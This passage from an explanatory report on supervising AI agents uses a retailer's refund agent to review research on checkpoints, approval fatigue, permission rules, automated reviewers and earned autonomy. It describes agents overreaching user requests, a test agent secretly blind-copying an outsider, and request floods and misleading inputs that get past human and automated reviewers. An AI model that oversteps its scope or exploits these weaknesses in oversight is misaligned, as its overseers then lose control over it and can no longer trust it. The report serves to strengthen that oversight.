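Here t is the time the check takes, P is the chance that every step since i is correct, and V(j) is the shortest expected time to finish from step j. The sum covers each step m where the first mistake could have occurred, with probability q(m). If the first mistake was at m, the person spends D(m) finding it and k explaining the correction, the agent spends R(m) redoing the steps from m to j, and the work continues from the last correct step. A program works backwards from the end of the task to find the checks that minimise the total expected time.

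Frequent checks waste time on steps that were fine, while infrequent checks lead to long searches for the error and a lot of repeated work. The right frequency depends on how reliable the steps are. In the paper's five-step example, the first two steps succeed 70% of the time and the others 85% to 90%. The model's schedule has frequent checks at the start and none between the last two steps.

Zhou and colleagues tested the schedule on 48 people from a university community, who supervised a simulated agent as it filled a shopping cart, edited images and played a cooking game. Each person did every task once with the model's checks and once with a check only at the end, and the agent made its mistake at the same point both times. The intermediate checks cut the average time by 13.5%, from 265 to 229 seconds. The reduction was 17% for shopping, 16% for the game and 7% for images. Of the 48 people,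 39 preferred the intermediate checks.

Nearly all the benefit came when the agent went wrong near the start, where the checks cut the time by about 29%. They cut it by 2% when the agent went wrong in the middle and added 4.5% when it went wrong near the end. This fits the finding that faults in long runs often start early, in a plan that nobody questions until much later.

The size of the saving depends on how often the agent makes mistakes, however. The simulated agent was set to finish only about a third of its tasks without a mistake, and the comparison used runs with a mistake built in. Current agents do much better on tasks this short, so the same checks would more often interrupt work that was going well. Participants also misjudged where checks were needed. They expected shopping to need few checks because it seemed easy, but agents often failed at it.

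The model has a more basic limit for a retailer, because it measures only time and assumes that the agent can redo any step, which isn't true of a payment. Zhou and colleagues suggest that future versions include mandatory checks before high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent appears to be. For the kettle, the most efficient time to check would be at step 3, when the agent settles on an order, and the last safe time is just before the payment at step 8. A single approval screen can serve both purposes if the agent does nothing irreversible between those points.

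### When stepping in makes things worse

Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) found in *The Intervention Paradox* that saving reviewers' time by having software predict which runs will fail and interrupt only those can do serious harm, even when the predictions are good. They trained a small critic model to predict failure from the steps so far. It scored 0.94 out of 1, where guessing would score 0.5. When the critic predicted failure, the software either undid the agent's last action and let it try again, or added a warning to the conversation.

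On a set of questions that require combining several facts, the MiniMax-M2.1 agent fell from 64% correct answers to about 38% with the undo method. The GLM-4.7 agent stayed at 70% in the best case, and the Qwen-3-8B agent lost 2 to 7 percentage points.

The explanation lies in what happens to runs that would have gone well. Let F be the share of runs that fail without intervention, r the share of those that intervention rescues, and x the share of otherwise successful runs that it ruins. The success rate changes by

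F·r − (1 − F)·x,

so intervention helps only if F > x / (r + x). When most runs succeed, there is little to rescue and a lot to ruin. In a household simulation where Qwen-3-8B failed 89% of the time in a pilot, intervention rescued about 12% of the failures and ruined about 56% of the successes. The threshold was therefore 82%, and intervention should have helped slightly. It did, by 2.8 percentage points in the full test of 202 tasks.

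Nearly all the damage on the question set came from interventions in the first two steps, when the agent already had the right answer. When told to try again, the agent often dropped that answer and began an unnecessary search, which triggered more interventions until the software reached its limit of three per task. The agent then often failed to recover, even with many steps left. Better prediction would not have helped much. For Qwen-3-8B, 57% of answers were correct with no intervention, 51% with the critic, and 49% with equally frequent interruptions at random. Even a perfect critic that intervened only in failing runs would have gained 4 to 8 points. Running the task twice and always picking the better result could have gained 7 to 11 points, because this doesn't disturb a run in progress.

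These results seem to contradict Zhou and colleagues, who found early checks the most valuable, but the checks were different. Their participants looked at the work, left it alone if it was correct and otherwise told the agent what was wrong. The critic's feedback was based only on a prediction and conveyed little more than that something might be wrong. The retailer can check early as long as employees reject an action only for a specific fault and tell the agent what it is, for example "the email is about the kettle, order 1169". If they only write "rejected", the agent might request the same €240 in another way or refuse the customer altogether.

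No people took part in the critic experiment, so its rates don't directly measure how employees would perform. But it suggests that the €5 assumed above for a wrongful block could be too low, since the agent may then spoil a case it had handled correctly. Vasudev and colleagues recommend a pilot of 50 to 100 tasks, with and without intervention, before intervention is switched on. That suits an agent that fails often. With a 1% error rate, 100 refunds would contain about one failure, too few to estimate how many a reviewer rescues. The retailer can still measure the harm from wrongful blocks by having employees reject 50 correct refunds on copies of its systems and developers count how many of those customers still get the right amount.

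## Measuring whether reviewers catch what they should

In the retailer's cost example, the gate on refunds paid for itself only if reviewers stopped at least 40% of the wrong ones. To check this, the retailer needs the catch rate, which is the share of wrong requests that reviewers stop. It also needs the false-block rate, which is the share of correct requests that they reject by mistake. The retailer can't calculate either rate from an ordinary approval log, which shows how often people clicked "approve" but not which requests were wrong.

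### What an approval rate leaves out

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of permission requests. We can't tell from this rate alone whether they were careless, because three people who each approve 930 of 1,000 requests could be very different reviewers.

| Reviewer | Wrong requests among the 1,000 | Wrong requests stopped | Correct requests blocked | Approval rate |
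|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makes no mistakes | 70 | 70 | 0 | 93% |
| Rejects 7% at random | 70 | 5 | 65 | 93% |
| Alert but too strict | 10 | 7 | 63 | 93% |

When an agent is usually right, even an excellent reviewer approves most of its actions. If 1% of refunds are wrong, a perfect reviewer approves 99% of all refunds, and someone who never looks approves 100%. Frequent rejections don't prove that review is good either. In the retailer's cost example, reviewers stopped 70% of the wrong refunds and blocked 2% of the correct ones. They would reject about 27 of every 1,000 refunds, about 20 of them by mistake.

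In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which covers late 2025 and early 2026, Anthropic also studied how supervision changes as people gain experience. New users of Claude Code approved everything automatically in about 20% of their sessions, and users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Users with around 10 sessions interrupted 5% of the agent's turns (each lasting from the user's message until the agent stopped), while more experienced users interrupted about 9%.

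Anthropic interprets this as a move from approving each action to watching the work and stepping in when necessary, but other explanations are possible. Claude Code required manual approval by default at the time, so some users may have changed a setting they disliked. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more correction, and people who found the agent unreliable may have given up long before their 750th session. Users most often interrupted to supply missing context or a correction (32%), while in 17% of cases they interrupted because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. The figures don't show how many mistakes users caught or missed.

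For businesses that build their own agents on Anthropic's models, the study estimated that a person was involved in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and 67% on complex ones, such as writing a compiler. These estimates are less certain than the Claude Code figures. Claude assigned the labels, and manual checks showed that it sometimes reported human involvement where there was none, so Anthropic treats the percentages as upper bounds. Claude also saw each tool call in isolation, so it could have missed a later review in a customer's own software. All the data come from one provider, and nearly half of these tool calls were for software engineering.

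Auto mode, in which a classifier reviews actions, has since become the default on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). A repeat of the study would therefore begin with people who had never had to approve each action.

Anthropic argues that laws should not require approval of every action, because this would slow work down without necessarily making it safer. The company has a commercial interest in that conclusion. Still, the argument is reasonable for programming, where people can test code before releasing it, but weaker for refunds, which go through in seconds.

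### Approval fatigue

Approval fatigue is the decline in a reviewer's attention as requests accumulate. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that Anthropic and the AI search company Perplexity both described it as a core vulnerability in submissions to a US government consultation. Attackers could also cause it by making an agent send so many requests that its owner stops reading them.

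*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that a reviewer's attention is limited, so sending a person more actions to review can make oversight less safe. Suppose the retailer's agent makes ten mistakes a day, six of them in its 80 refund requests. If employees review only the refunds and stop 70% of the wrong ones, they prevent about four mistakes. If they review all 1,600 steps, they see all ten mistakes, but if the extra work cuts their catch rate to 30%, they prevent only three. These catch rates are invented, and the retailer would have to measure how quickly its own employees' catch rate falls as they review more.

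### When people write the rules in advance

People can save attention by deciding in advance what an agent may do. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this with 113 US adults who did not work in software. Each supervised the same simulated assistant through a scripted day of 18 actions involving email, a calendar and a trip. Eleven actions were necessary for the day's tasks. The other seven were overreach, which means they went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

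One group approved or denied every action. In another, a model let eight harmless actions through and referred the other ten to the participant, including all seven cases of overreach. The remaining participants first set four rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information.

| | Approve every action | Model screens first | Own rules |
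|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Approval requests per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Time spent, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |
| Overreach requests that the person approved | 40% | 46% | 67% |

After statistical adjustment, people with their own rules blocked 20 percentage points less overreach than people who approved every action (95% confidence interval 8 to 32). The difference from the group with a model was 14.5 points but was not statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

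The rules gave little protection because most of them left the decision open. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. Of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead in this group, a person had approved 133 when the assistant asked, and only 15 ran automatically. Yan argues that "ask" looks like a cautious compromise but blocks nothing by itself, and that it lets people say they care about a decision without committing to an answer. For private information, "never" would have blocked two cases of overreach and no useful actions, yet 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask" and only ten chose "never".

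This doesn't explain why people with their own rules approved a larger share of the overreach they were asked about. Selection may explain some of the difference, since anyone who chose "never" was not asked, which left the decisions to more permissive people. But it cannot explain all of it, because the group blocked less overreach in total, even counting what its "never" rules stopped. Fatigue is an unlikely explanation, because these participants saw fewer requests than the people who approved everything, and a typical session lasted about 11 minutes.

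No real money or data was at stake. Some of the overreach may have been welcome, so approving overreach is not always a reviewer's mistake. In every group, at least 84% of those asked let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight. Yan also recruited extra people for the rules group after random assignment had ended, but the result was similar without them.

Participants in all three groups felt equally in control, so the retailer can't judge a gate by asking employees whether they feel in control. It should use "ask" only where a person has something to decide. The payment tool should enforce fixed rules, such as the ban on second refunds. Yan suggests that software could turn repeated decisions into narrower rules, for example by allowing messages to familiar recipients but still asking about new ones.

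### What the reviewer sees

The employee who approved the kettle refund saw too little to notice the mistake, and users of programming agents can have the same problem. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collects 290 public reports of agents damaging, deleting or leaking files, or of flaws that would let them do so. Human review was a factor in 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user had allowed actions to run without approval, and in 31 the approval request was uninformative (some reports involved both problems).

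The requests usually showed a command rather than its effect on files. For example, "python3 setup.py" looks like a routine installation, but approving it runs whatever the script contains, which could delete a folder. Like other collections of user reports, this one can't show how often the problem occurs. An AI system also did much of the labelling, although the researchers labelled the first 100 reports themselves and reviewed the rest.

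Zhong and colleagues propose letting the agent work on a staged copy and showing the user which files changed before making the changes permanent. They built such a system and tested it on 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects. The agents noticed and reversed the damage in eight. In the other three, the changes remained in the staging area, where a user could still reject them. On 112 routine tasks, the system matched the usual 99% success rate with fewer interruptions. Staging can't help once an agent has read a password, so the system asks before allowing access to sensitive files.

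A retailer can't stage a payment that has already left its account, so the employee has to see the effect beforehand. Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026), in *Approve What, Exactly?*, argue that an approval protects an action only if the agent cannot produce the approval itself and the approval covers exactly what will run. In October 2026 they presented a system that works as follows:

1. A gateway on a separate computer receives the agent's tool call and puts it into a standard form.
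2. The gateway writes the approval request from the call itself. Any explanation from the agent appears in a box marked as untrusted.
3. The reviewer approves on a phone, which signs a code calculated from the call.
4. The gateway runs the stored call once. If anything in the call had changed, the code would no longer match.

European rules already require something similar for online payments, where the approval code is valid only for the amount and payee the customer saw. Agent software is often less strict. Kodathala and colleagues examined eight tools for running agents and found that in four of them, the action could change after it was approved.

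In one test, a user asked an agent to email a report to their boss, and the agent secretly blind-copied an outsider. All 15 language models reviewing the email approved it based on the agent's own description, but refused it when they saw the request written by the gateway, which listed both recipients. Across all the attacks in this comparison, using the gateway's version raised the catch rate from 30% to 98%. The models also refused 16% of harmless requests that resembled attacks, mostly because of a flaw in the test materials.

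In simulations of a human reviewer, an agent that flooded the system with requests still succeeded 45% to 60% of the time. No people took part, so the improvement for human reviewers is unknown.

At the retailer, such a request would accurately show a €240 refund for the coffee machine, but the employee would need the customer's email to see that it was the wrong refund.

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three user studies of an agent that operates a computer. People missed small but important errors when they read the agent's step-by-step record. A new display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped them find errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy. The retailer should therefore judge a new approval screen by the mistakes employees catch with it, not by their speed or how much they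 like it.

### Measuring the quality of review

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes how carefully people think they checked, what they did to check, and whether they dealt with an error. In the study, 36 people each completed six short programming tasks with an AI agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the automatic checks didn't reveal. Participants knew these checks covered only basic functions.

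Participants fixed 28 of the 71 hidden defects for which there were results. After 34 of the 43 failures, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5, so their confidence gave almost no warning of a missed defect. Skill in the programming language was a better predictor of success, since beginners fixed 17% of the defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

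People also spent longer on tasks where they fixed the defect, averaging 10.8 minutes compared with 5.8 where they didn't, though some of the extra time must have gone into the repair. A visible failure made people more alert, but apparently not for long. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came directly after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. These numbers are small, and the tasks differed in difficulty.

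Hsu and colleagues use this kind of evidence to classify agents at banks. On their scale of autonomy, T2 means a person approves every material action and sees exactly what it will affect. At T3, the agent handles the whole task and asks for help when it is uncertain or meets a defined hazard. If the log shows that employees approve by reflex, the agent counts as T3 even if the bank's software requires approval.

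To tell the difference, they suggest looking at how long approvals take, how often reviewers edit or reject a proposal, and whether the screen names the specific account or file. They also suggest occasionally inserting harmless proposals with a known error and intercepting them before they take effect. The retailer could add a second check on a random sample of finished decisions.

| Measure | Warning sign at the retailer | Why it can mislead |
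|---|---|---|
| Time to decide | Employees approve nearly everything within seconds | Easy cases are quick, and an open screen doesn't prove that anyone is reading |
| Edits | Nobody ever corrects an order number or amount | The agent may rarely need correction |
| Rejections | Nobody has rejected a refund for weeks | Many rejections may be mistakes |
| Second check on a sample | A colleague finds wrong refunds among the approved ones | Missed mistakes are rare, and the colleague may miss them too |
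| Planted errors | Employees approve refunds that the retailer knows are wrong | The errors may be easier or harder to spot than real ones |

Planting errors is the only quick, direct way to measure the catch rate. If 1% of refunds are wrong and employees stop 70% of those, 1,000 approved refunds will contain only about three missed mistakes, so rechecking a few hundred would reveal almost nothing about the catch rate. Rechecking works better for rejections, because there are few enough to recheck them all and count the correct refunds that employees blocked.

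Suppose the retailer plants 20 wrong refunds over several weeks and employees stop 14. The estimated catch rate is 70%, with a 95% confidence interval of 48% to 85%. The whole interval is above the 40% needed for the gate to pay for itself. If employees stop ten, the interval is 30% to 70%, which includes 40%, so the retailer needs more tests. Without planted refunds, it would take about 2,000 real refunds to produce 20 mistakes, and the retailer would never learn about some of those mistakes.

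The planted errors should resemble mistakes the agent has made, such as refunding the wrong one of a customer's two orders. If every test is a refund far larger than the item's price, employees will pass without reading the emails. If an employee approves a planted refund, the harness must stop it before it reaches the payment system. The retailer should tell staff that it runs these tests, and use the results to improve the screen and the workload before it blames anyone. If everyone misses the same error, the screen is a more likely cause than carelessness.

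### Automated reviewers

The classifier in Anthropic's auto mode first runs a fast check that flags any action that might be dangerous, then a slower check that examines the flagged actions more carefully. It sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't lead it to approve an action.

In Anthropic's tests, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions and approved 17% of 52 real actions that had gone beyond what the user authorised. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be about 9% to 30%. The 52 actions came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or somebody had flagged it afterwards, so the test left out any that nobody noticed. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. Anthropic advises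 against using auto mode in place of careful human review for high-stakes systems.

OpenAI's version, for Codex, reviews only actions that would take the agent outside its sandbox. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation, it changes the reviewer but gives the agent no additional permissions. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) illustrates its effect with 10,000 actions inside the company, of which 720 would have required a person's approval. The automated reviewer approved 713 of these and refused seven. Codex found a safer alternative for four of the seven, and the other three reached a person.

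The reviewer caught 90.3% of invented cases in which an agent overstepped. But testers found ways to mislead it into approving commands, and Trębacz and colleagues warn against treating it as a guarantee of security.

Cursor, which makes a programming tool, has a similar reviewer. Gomes and McPeak report in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that it blocks about 4% of the actions it examines and that about 7% of chats are interrupted at least once. They give no miss rate, so these figures, like a human approval rate, don't show whether the reviewer catches what it should.

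Independent tests have produced much worse results than the companies' own. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Code, Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code on 128 tasks, such as cancelling jobs and deleting old files, and recorded how often each reviewer approved actions outside the permitted scope. They then added a sentence to each request stating what the agent was allowed to change, and had the reviewers judge the same actions again.

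| Test | Wrong actions approved | Correct actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, by Anthropic | 17% of 52 | 0.4% |
| Codex, by OpenAI | 9.7% of invented cases | 0.9% |
| Claude Code, by Yang and colleagues | 54% of 24 | 37% |
| Codex, by Yang and colleagues | 93% of 84 | 10% |
| Qwen Code, by Yang and colleagues | 80% of 35 | 31% |
| Claude Code, limits stated | 8% | 2% |
| Codex, limits stated | 20–26% | 3% |
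| Qwen Code, limits stated | 20% | 2% |

The companies mostly tested for actions that look dangerous, while Yang and colleagues used requests that didn't make clear what the agent was allowed to do. In one, the agent had to delete old files for certain projects but wasn't told whose files it could remove. Of the 143 wrong actions, 132 broke a rule that wasn't in the request or anything else the agent had read. A human reviewer who didn't know the rule could have missed the violation too.

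Using a more capable model as the reviewer did not reduce the number of misses for Codex or Qwen Code. For Claude Code, misses fell from ten to one, but only because the stronger model refused to judge the uncertain cases and the software treats a refusal as a block. Stating the limits also helped the agents themselves. When they repeated all 128 tasks with an extra sentence giving the limits, none proposed an action outside the permitted scope. This is close to a best case, since the researchers took the sentences from the answer key and a real user might forget a rule.

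An automated reviewer at the retailer would therefore need the refund policy in writing, including rules that employees take for granted, such as refunding only the item the customer complained about. It could screen every refund, and employees could decide the ones it flags and a random share of the rest. The retailer can measure both by giving them the same planted errors, and should also compare which errors each misses. If the software and the employees both approve a refund for the coffee machine when the email mentions a kettle, using the two together will not stop that mistake.

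## Relaxing and restoring approval as results come in

A retailer that starts by requiring employees to approve its agent's large refunds learns about the agent from each of their decisions, and can loosen this gate if the agent does well. The Singapore Consensus of 2026, a set of research priorities with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, treats this as part of human oversight. It says an organisation may relax approval once an agent has proved reliable, so that autonomy is "earned rather than granted by default". Approval can also fade out of habit, which may have happened when experienced Claude Code users approved more actions automatically. Under the Consensus's principle, an organisation would instead base the decision on performance data, but the principle doesn't specify how many good results are enough.

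### Utah's acne pilot

Utah has set out the steps in advance for an AI that prescribes acne treatments to adults. Nolla Health, the company behind it, began a one-year pilot there in autumn 2026. *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026) describes three stages.

| Stage | Patients | What a physician does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The first 100 | Approves each prescription before the patient receives it |
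| 2 | 500 | Reviews prescriptions daily, after the AI has issued them |
| 3 | Later patients | Reviews a sample every week |

The AI uses facial images and structured clinical data to choose from preapproved treatments. This makes it more like a workflow than like the retailer's refund agent, and easier to test.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's contract with the company, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), permits only what an attached proposal and safety protocol describe. The company, the office and the state's licensing division must all sign any change to the proposal. According to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, Nolla may prescribe only preapproved drugs applied to the skin, and only for low-acuity acne.

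The office requires AI systems in its prescribing pilots to stop and hand a case to a person if the patient seems to be getting worse, the identity or records don't match, or any safety concern comes up. Patients can also ask for a human without giving a reason. The office says it writes its agreements so that a company gains nothing by handing over fewer cases.

Even after the hundredth patient, the AI ordinarily has to reach a set rate of agreement with the clinicians who check it before the pilot can move to the next stage. If it falls short, it stays at the current stage. The office can also end a pilot agreement at any time and for any reason.

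Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Regulatory Relief Process*, companies in its health pilots send the office monthly figures on performance, safety and adverse events. The office also expects a quarterly public report that gives the current stage, the results that justified each advance, and how often human reviewers disagreed with the AI compared with how often they disagreed with each other.

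A licensed physician remains the prescriber of record throughout, even for prescriptions that no physician saw before the AI issued them. An investigator would therefore need a record of which prescriptions a physician approved individually and which the AI issued under the protocol.

A draft law that Utah posted in November 2026 would not count review after the fact or checks on a sample as "meaningful review", according to Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026). The draft also excludes review by a clinician who, like the employee who approved the €240 refund, has too little time or information to judge the case. AI systems that act before a clinician reviews the case could operate only under a temporary agreement like Nolla's.

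### What 100 faultless cases can prove

Suppose reviewers find no errors in n cases. If the true error rate is p and the cases are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper bound on p, at one-sided 95% confidence, is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

p_max = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

This gives about 3% for 100 cases and 0.6% for 500. Dividing 3 by the number of cases gives nearly the same answer.

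| Faultless cases | Upper bound on the error rate | Upper bound if reviewers recognise only 70% of errors | Chance that an error with a rate of 1 in 2,000 has not yet occurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% | 4.2% | 95% |
| 250 | 1.2% | 1.7% | 88% |
| 500 | 0.6% | 0.9% | 78% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.14% | 22% |

The formula covers only errors that reviewers recognise. A physician who assesses the same photo as the AI may make the same mistake, and it may go unnoticed until the patient comes back. If reviewers recognise a share d of the errors, the bound has to be divided by d, as in the third column.

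The last column shows why a rare, severe error can go unnoticed. Suppose the AI mistakes a dangerous skin condition for acne once in 2,000 patients. It would probably get through 500 patients without making this mistake, but over 50,000 patients it would make it about 25 times. Testing would find such errors slowly, because a 95% chance of seeing at least one requires about 6,000 cases. Limits on what the AI may do give earlier protection. The Utah office says it is more reluctant to test uses in which a mistake could do serious or lasting damage.

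The cases also have to be similar to those that will follow. Another company in Utah, Doctronic, uses AI to renew existing prescriptions. Its pilot could at first leave the initial stage after 250 prescriptions in total, but the state changed this to 250 in each group of medications. Under the old rule, one group might have supplied only ten of the 250. Even if all ten were faultless, the upper bound on that group's error rate would be 26%, compared with 1.2% after 250 faultless cases.

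After a group has passed, reviewers check a random sample of about 10% of its prescriptions, according to the law firm Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*. At that rate, collecting another 500 reviewed cases would take about 5,000 prescriptions. An organisation that loosens a gate therefore learns about later errors more slowly. This is a reason to review every case after the fact for a while, as Nolla's second stage does, before moving to a sample.

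Despite these safeguards, an April 2026 letter from the state's Medical Licensing Board strongly recommended suspending the Doctronic pilot, as Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State’s Regulatory Sandbox Program* reports. Eleven of the board's 14 members signed it, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026).

Nolla is unlikely to get through its first stage without a disagreement. The company says clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its AI's recommendations in real cases. If they disagreed with 4%, the chance of 100 agreements in a row would be less than 2%. Four disagreements in 100 cases would put the upper bound on the disagreement rate at about 9%.

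Two dermatologists may reasonably choose different creams, so a disagreement is not always an error. The comparison between human reviewers in Utah's public reports provides a useful baseline. If reviewers disagree with each other in 4% of cases, it is unremarkable for them to disagree with the AI at the same rate. But physicians who see the AI's choice first may go along with it, which would inflate the agreement rate. Having them decide some cases before they see the AI's answer would test for this.

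### When the refund gate stops paying for itself

In the retailer's earlier figures, the gate costs €1.60 per refund and each wrong refund causes an avoidable loss of €400. The gate therefore pays for itself only if p·d, the share of reviewed refunds that employees rightly stop, is above 0.4%. The retailer can calculate this share from the approval log once somebody has rechecked the rejections, without knowing p or d separately.

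To be 95% confident that the share of refunds justifiably rejected is below 0.4%, the retailer needs about 750 reviewed refunds without a justified rejection. At 20 large refunds a day, that takes a little over five weeks. The test is strict. An agent with a long-run rate of one justified rejection per 1,000 refunds would have less than an even chance of passing.

The retailer could instead allow one justified rejection in about 1,200 refunds, but it has to choose the rule before it starts. If it began with the first rule and switched to the second after a rejection, an agent exactly at the 0.4% limit would pass about 8% of the time instead of 5%.

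Before loosening the gate, the retailer should plant errors to check that employees still read the requests, and fix the review process first if they don't. If employees stop 14 of 20 planted refunds but find nothing wrong with 750 real ones, the agent is probably doing well.

Even then, the retailer can relax the gate in steps. It might raise the limit from €100 to €200 but still require approval when a customer has several recent orders and the email doesn't name the product. The agent is most likely to repeat the kettle mistake in those cases, and the retailer would learn little about them from 750 mostly easy refunds.

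### Why a good record expires

The main objection to earned autonomy is that past performance reflects a particular combination of model, instructions, tools and users. If the retailer switches to a new model, the 750 refunds show how the old model performed. The new one may do better on average but still misread emails that the old one understood. Changing the instructions or the lookup tool can also introduce new errors.

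An agent can also change without a new release. The Singapore Consensus describes agents that learn from their interactions as a moving target for risk assessment. It cites work from Shanghai AI Lab in which storing particular experiences in memory made an agent less safe. If the retailer's agent keeps notes on past cases, one badly handled refund could affect how it handles later ones.

Relaxing a gate may change how customers behave. Once they learn that nobody checks refunds below €200, some may send more false claims for €190. The retailer collected its evidence while employees were still checking refunds below €200, so it can't assume that the error rate will stay the same.

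The objection is a good reason to put an expiry condition on every relaxation, but not to keep every gate forever. If the retailer ignored past results, it could never justify removing a gate, even for an agent that had handled the same kind of refund correctly for years. Its reviewers would also have to keep giving their attention to requests that rarely need it.

### When to restore the gate

The assumptions behind the bound show when the retailer can no longer rely on it.

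| Event | Why the old results no longer suffice | What needs approval again | When to relax again |
|---|---|---|---|
| New model version or instructions | A different system produced them | Every type of action that had a gate before | After a new trial of the planned length |
| New tool | They include no actions with that tool | Every consequential action that uses the tool | When the tool has its own record of results |
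| Incident | The error may be more common or harmful than assumed, or reviewers may have missed earlier cases | The type of action involved, at once | After a tested repair and a new trial |
| Shift in the kind of cases | The earlier cases were different | The kind of case that has become more common | After enough reviewed cases of that kind |

The retailer first has to know when it is running a **new model version**. If it rents the model, it should ask for a fixed version and have the harness record which version handled each refund. Utah's draft law would similarly require hospitals to record in writing which version of each AI tool they run, as Nonalgorithmic notes. Repeated test runs on old cases can reveal obvious faults before the retailer uses the new version with customers, but they can't show how it handles new kinds of email.

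A new tool can make existing permissions riskier. An agent that can only send refunds to the original payment card is fairly safe from fraud. If developers add a tool that changes a customer's bank details, the same agent could send an €80 refund to a stranger. The retailer should therefore require approval both for changes to bank details and for refunds that follow them.

After an incident, the response should depend on the harm. One severe error, such as revealing a customer's address to someone else, is enough to restore the approval gate. A single small overpayment may be within the error rate the retailer accepted, so small errors should restore the gate only when they reach a threshold. Suppose staff check 40 random refunds a week, the accepted error rate is 0.5%, and two errors in one week restore the gate. While the error rate stays at 0.5%, this rule would cause a false alarm in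 fewer than 2% of weeks, or about once a year. If the rate rose to 5%, the rule would have a 60% chance of detecting it each week, but at 2% only a 19% chance. The retailer should therefore also add up errors over several weeks to detect smaller increases.

A **change in the mix of cases** can raise the error rate even if the agent hasn't changed. Suppose a retailer's agent gets 5% of refunds wrong when a customer has several recent orders and 0.1% wrong otherwise. If these difficult cases rise from 10% to 40% of refunds before Christmas, the overall error rate goes from about 0.6% to 2.1%. The retailer can notice the change before anyone complains by tracking how many customers have several recent orders, which products they return and how large the refunds are.

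The harness should restore the gate automatically when a version changes or a threshold is reached, because waiting for a meeting would let more refunds through. The agent must have no access to these settings. The response can also be gradual. The Singapore Consensus describes an IBM framework that starts by limiting how often an agent can use its tools and shuts the agent down only in critical cases. The retailer could lower the limit on total daily refunds while somebody investigates a small rise in errors.

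Restoring a gate also requires people to staff it. At three minutes per review, checking the 20 large refunds takes an hour a day, and checking all 80 refunds takes four hours. If the employees who used to check refunds have moved to other work, requests will pile up just when the agent is least reliable. The retailer could keep a few of them in practice by having them review the weekly sample and the planted errors.

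## Auditing the agent before release

The retailer can learn a lot about its agent from live results, but only after the agent has started handling customers' money. Before release, the retailer needs evidence that the agent pays a refund when an employee approves it and stops when an employee rejects it. An auditor can look for this evidence in the supplier's documents, in the code and settings, or in test runs. Running the same tests many times gives the strongest evidence, while reading documents is the quickest method but gives the weakest.

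### What suppliers disclose

Suppose the retailer is considering buying a ready-made agent. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) recorded in *The 2025 AI Agent Index* what the developers of 30 widely used agents had made public by 31 December 2025. For each agent, they filled in 45 fields on matters such as approval requirements, emergency stops and outside testing. They used documentation, websites and demos, and gave the companies four weeks to correct mistakes, but did not test the agents' behaviour.

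| What the researchers found | Agents, of 30 |
|---|---|
| A safety report on the agent itself | 4 |
| Sandboxing or similar isolation | 9 |
| Testing by a third party | 3 |
| No results from internal safety tests | 25 |
| Detailed traces of the agent's actions | 10 |
| A way to pause or stop the agent | 20 |

The four agents with their own safety reports were ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. Most other developers published no safety report for their agent or relied on one about the underlying model. The retailer can't learn from a model report whether the agent waits for approval, because that depends on the harness, the tools and the settings.

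Settings matter most on platforms where businesses assemble their own agents. HubSpot's platform, for example, requires approval for actions by default, but agents that start automatically can run without approval. HubSpot reported that an outside firm had tested its security, but Staufer and colleagues found no description of the method or the results. A buyer therefore couldn't tell whether the test covered the configuration it planned to use.

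As with the documents that Shi and DiFranzo examined, missing information doesn't prove that a safeguard is missing. "None found" means the researchers found nothing public, while "none" means they confirmed that the feature doesn't exist. Developers gave substantive comments on only four of the 30 entries. The figures are also almost a year old and exclude agents built for a single field, such as customer service.

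Disclosure was already poor in February 2025, when *The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025) found ample information about what agents could do but little about safety. The retailer can use the index's empty fields as a list of questions for a supplier. It should also ask for test records, because a supplier's statement that it tests approvals doesn't show that it does.

### Reading the code and the settings

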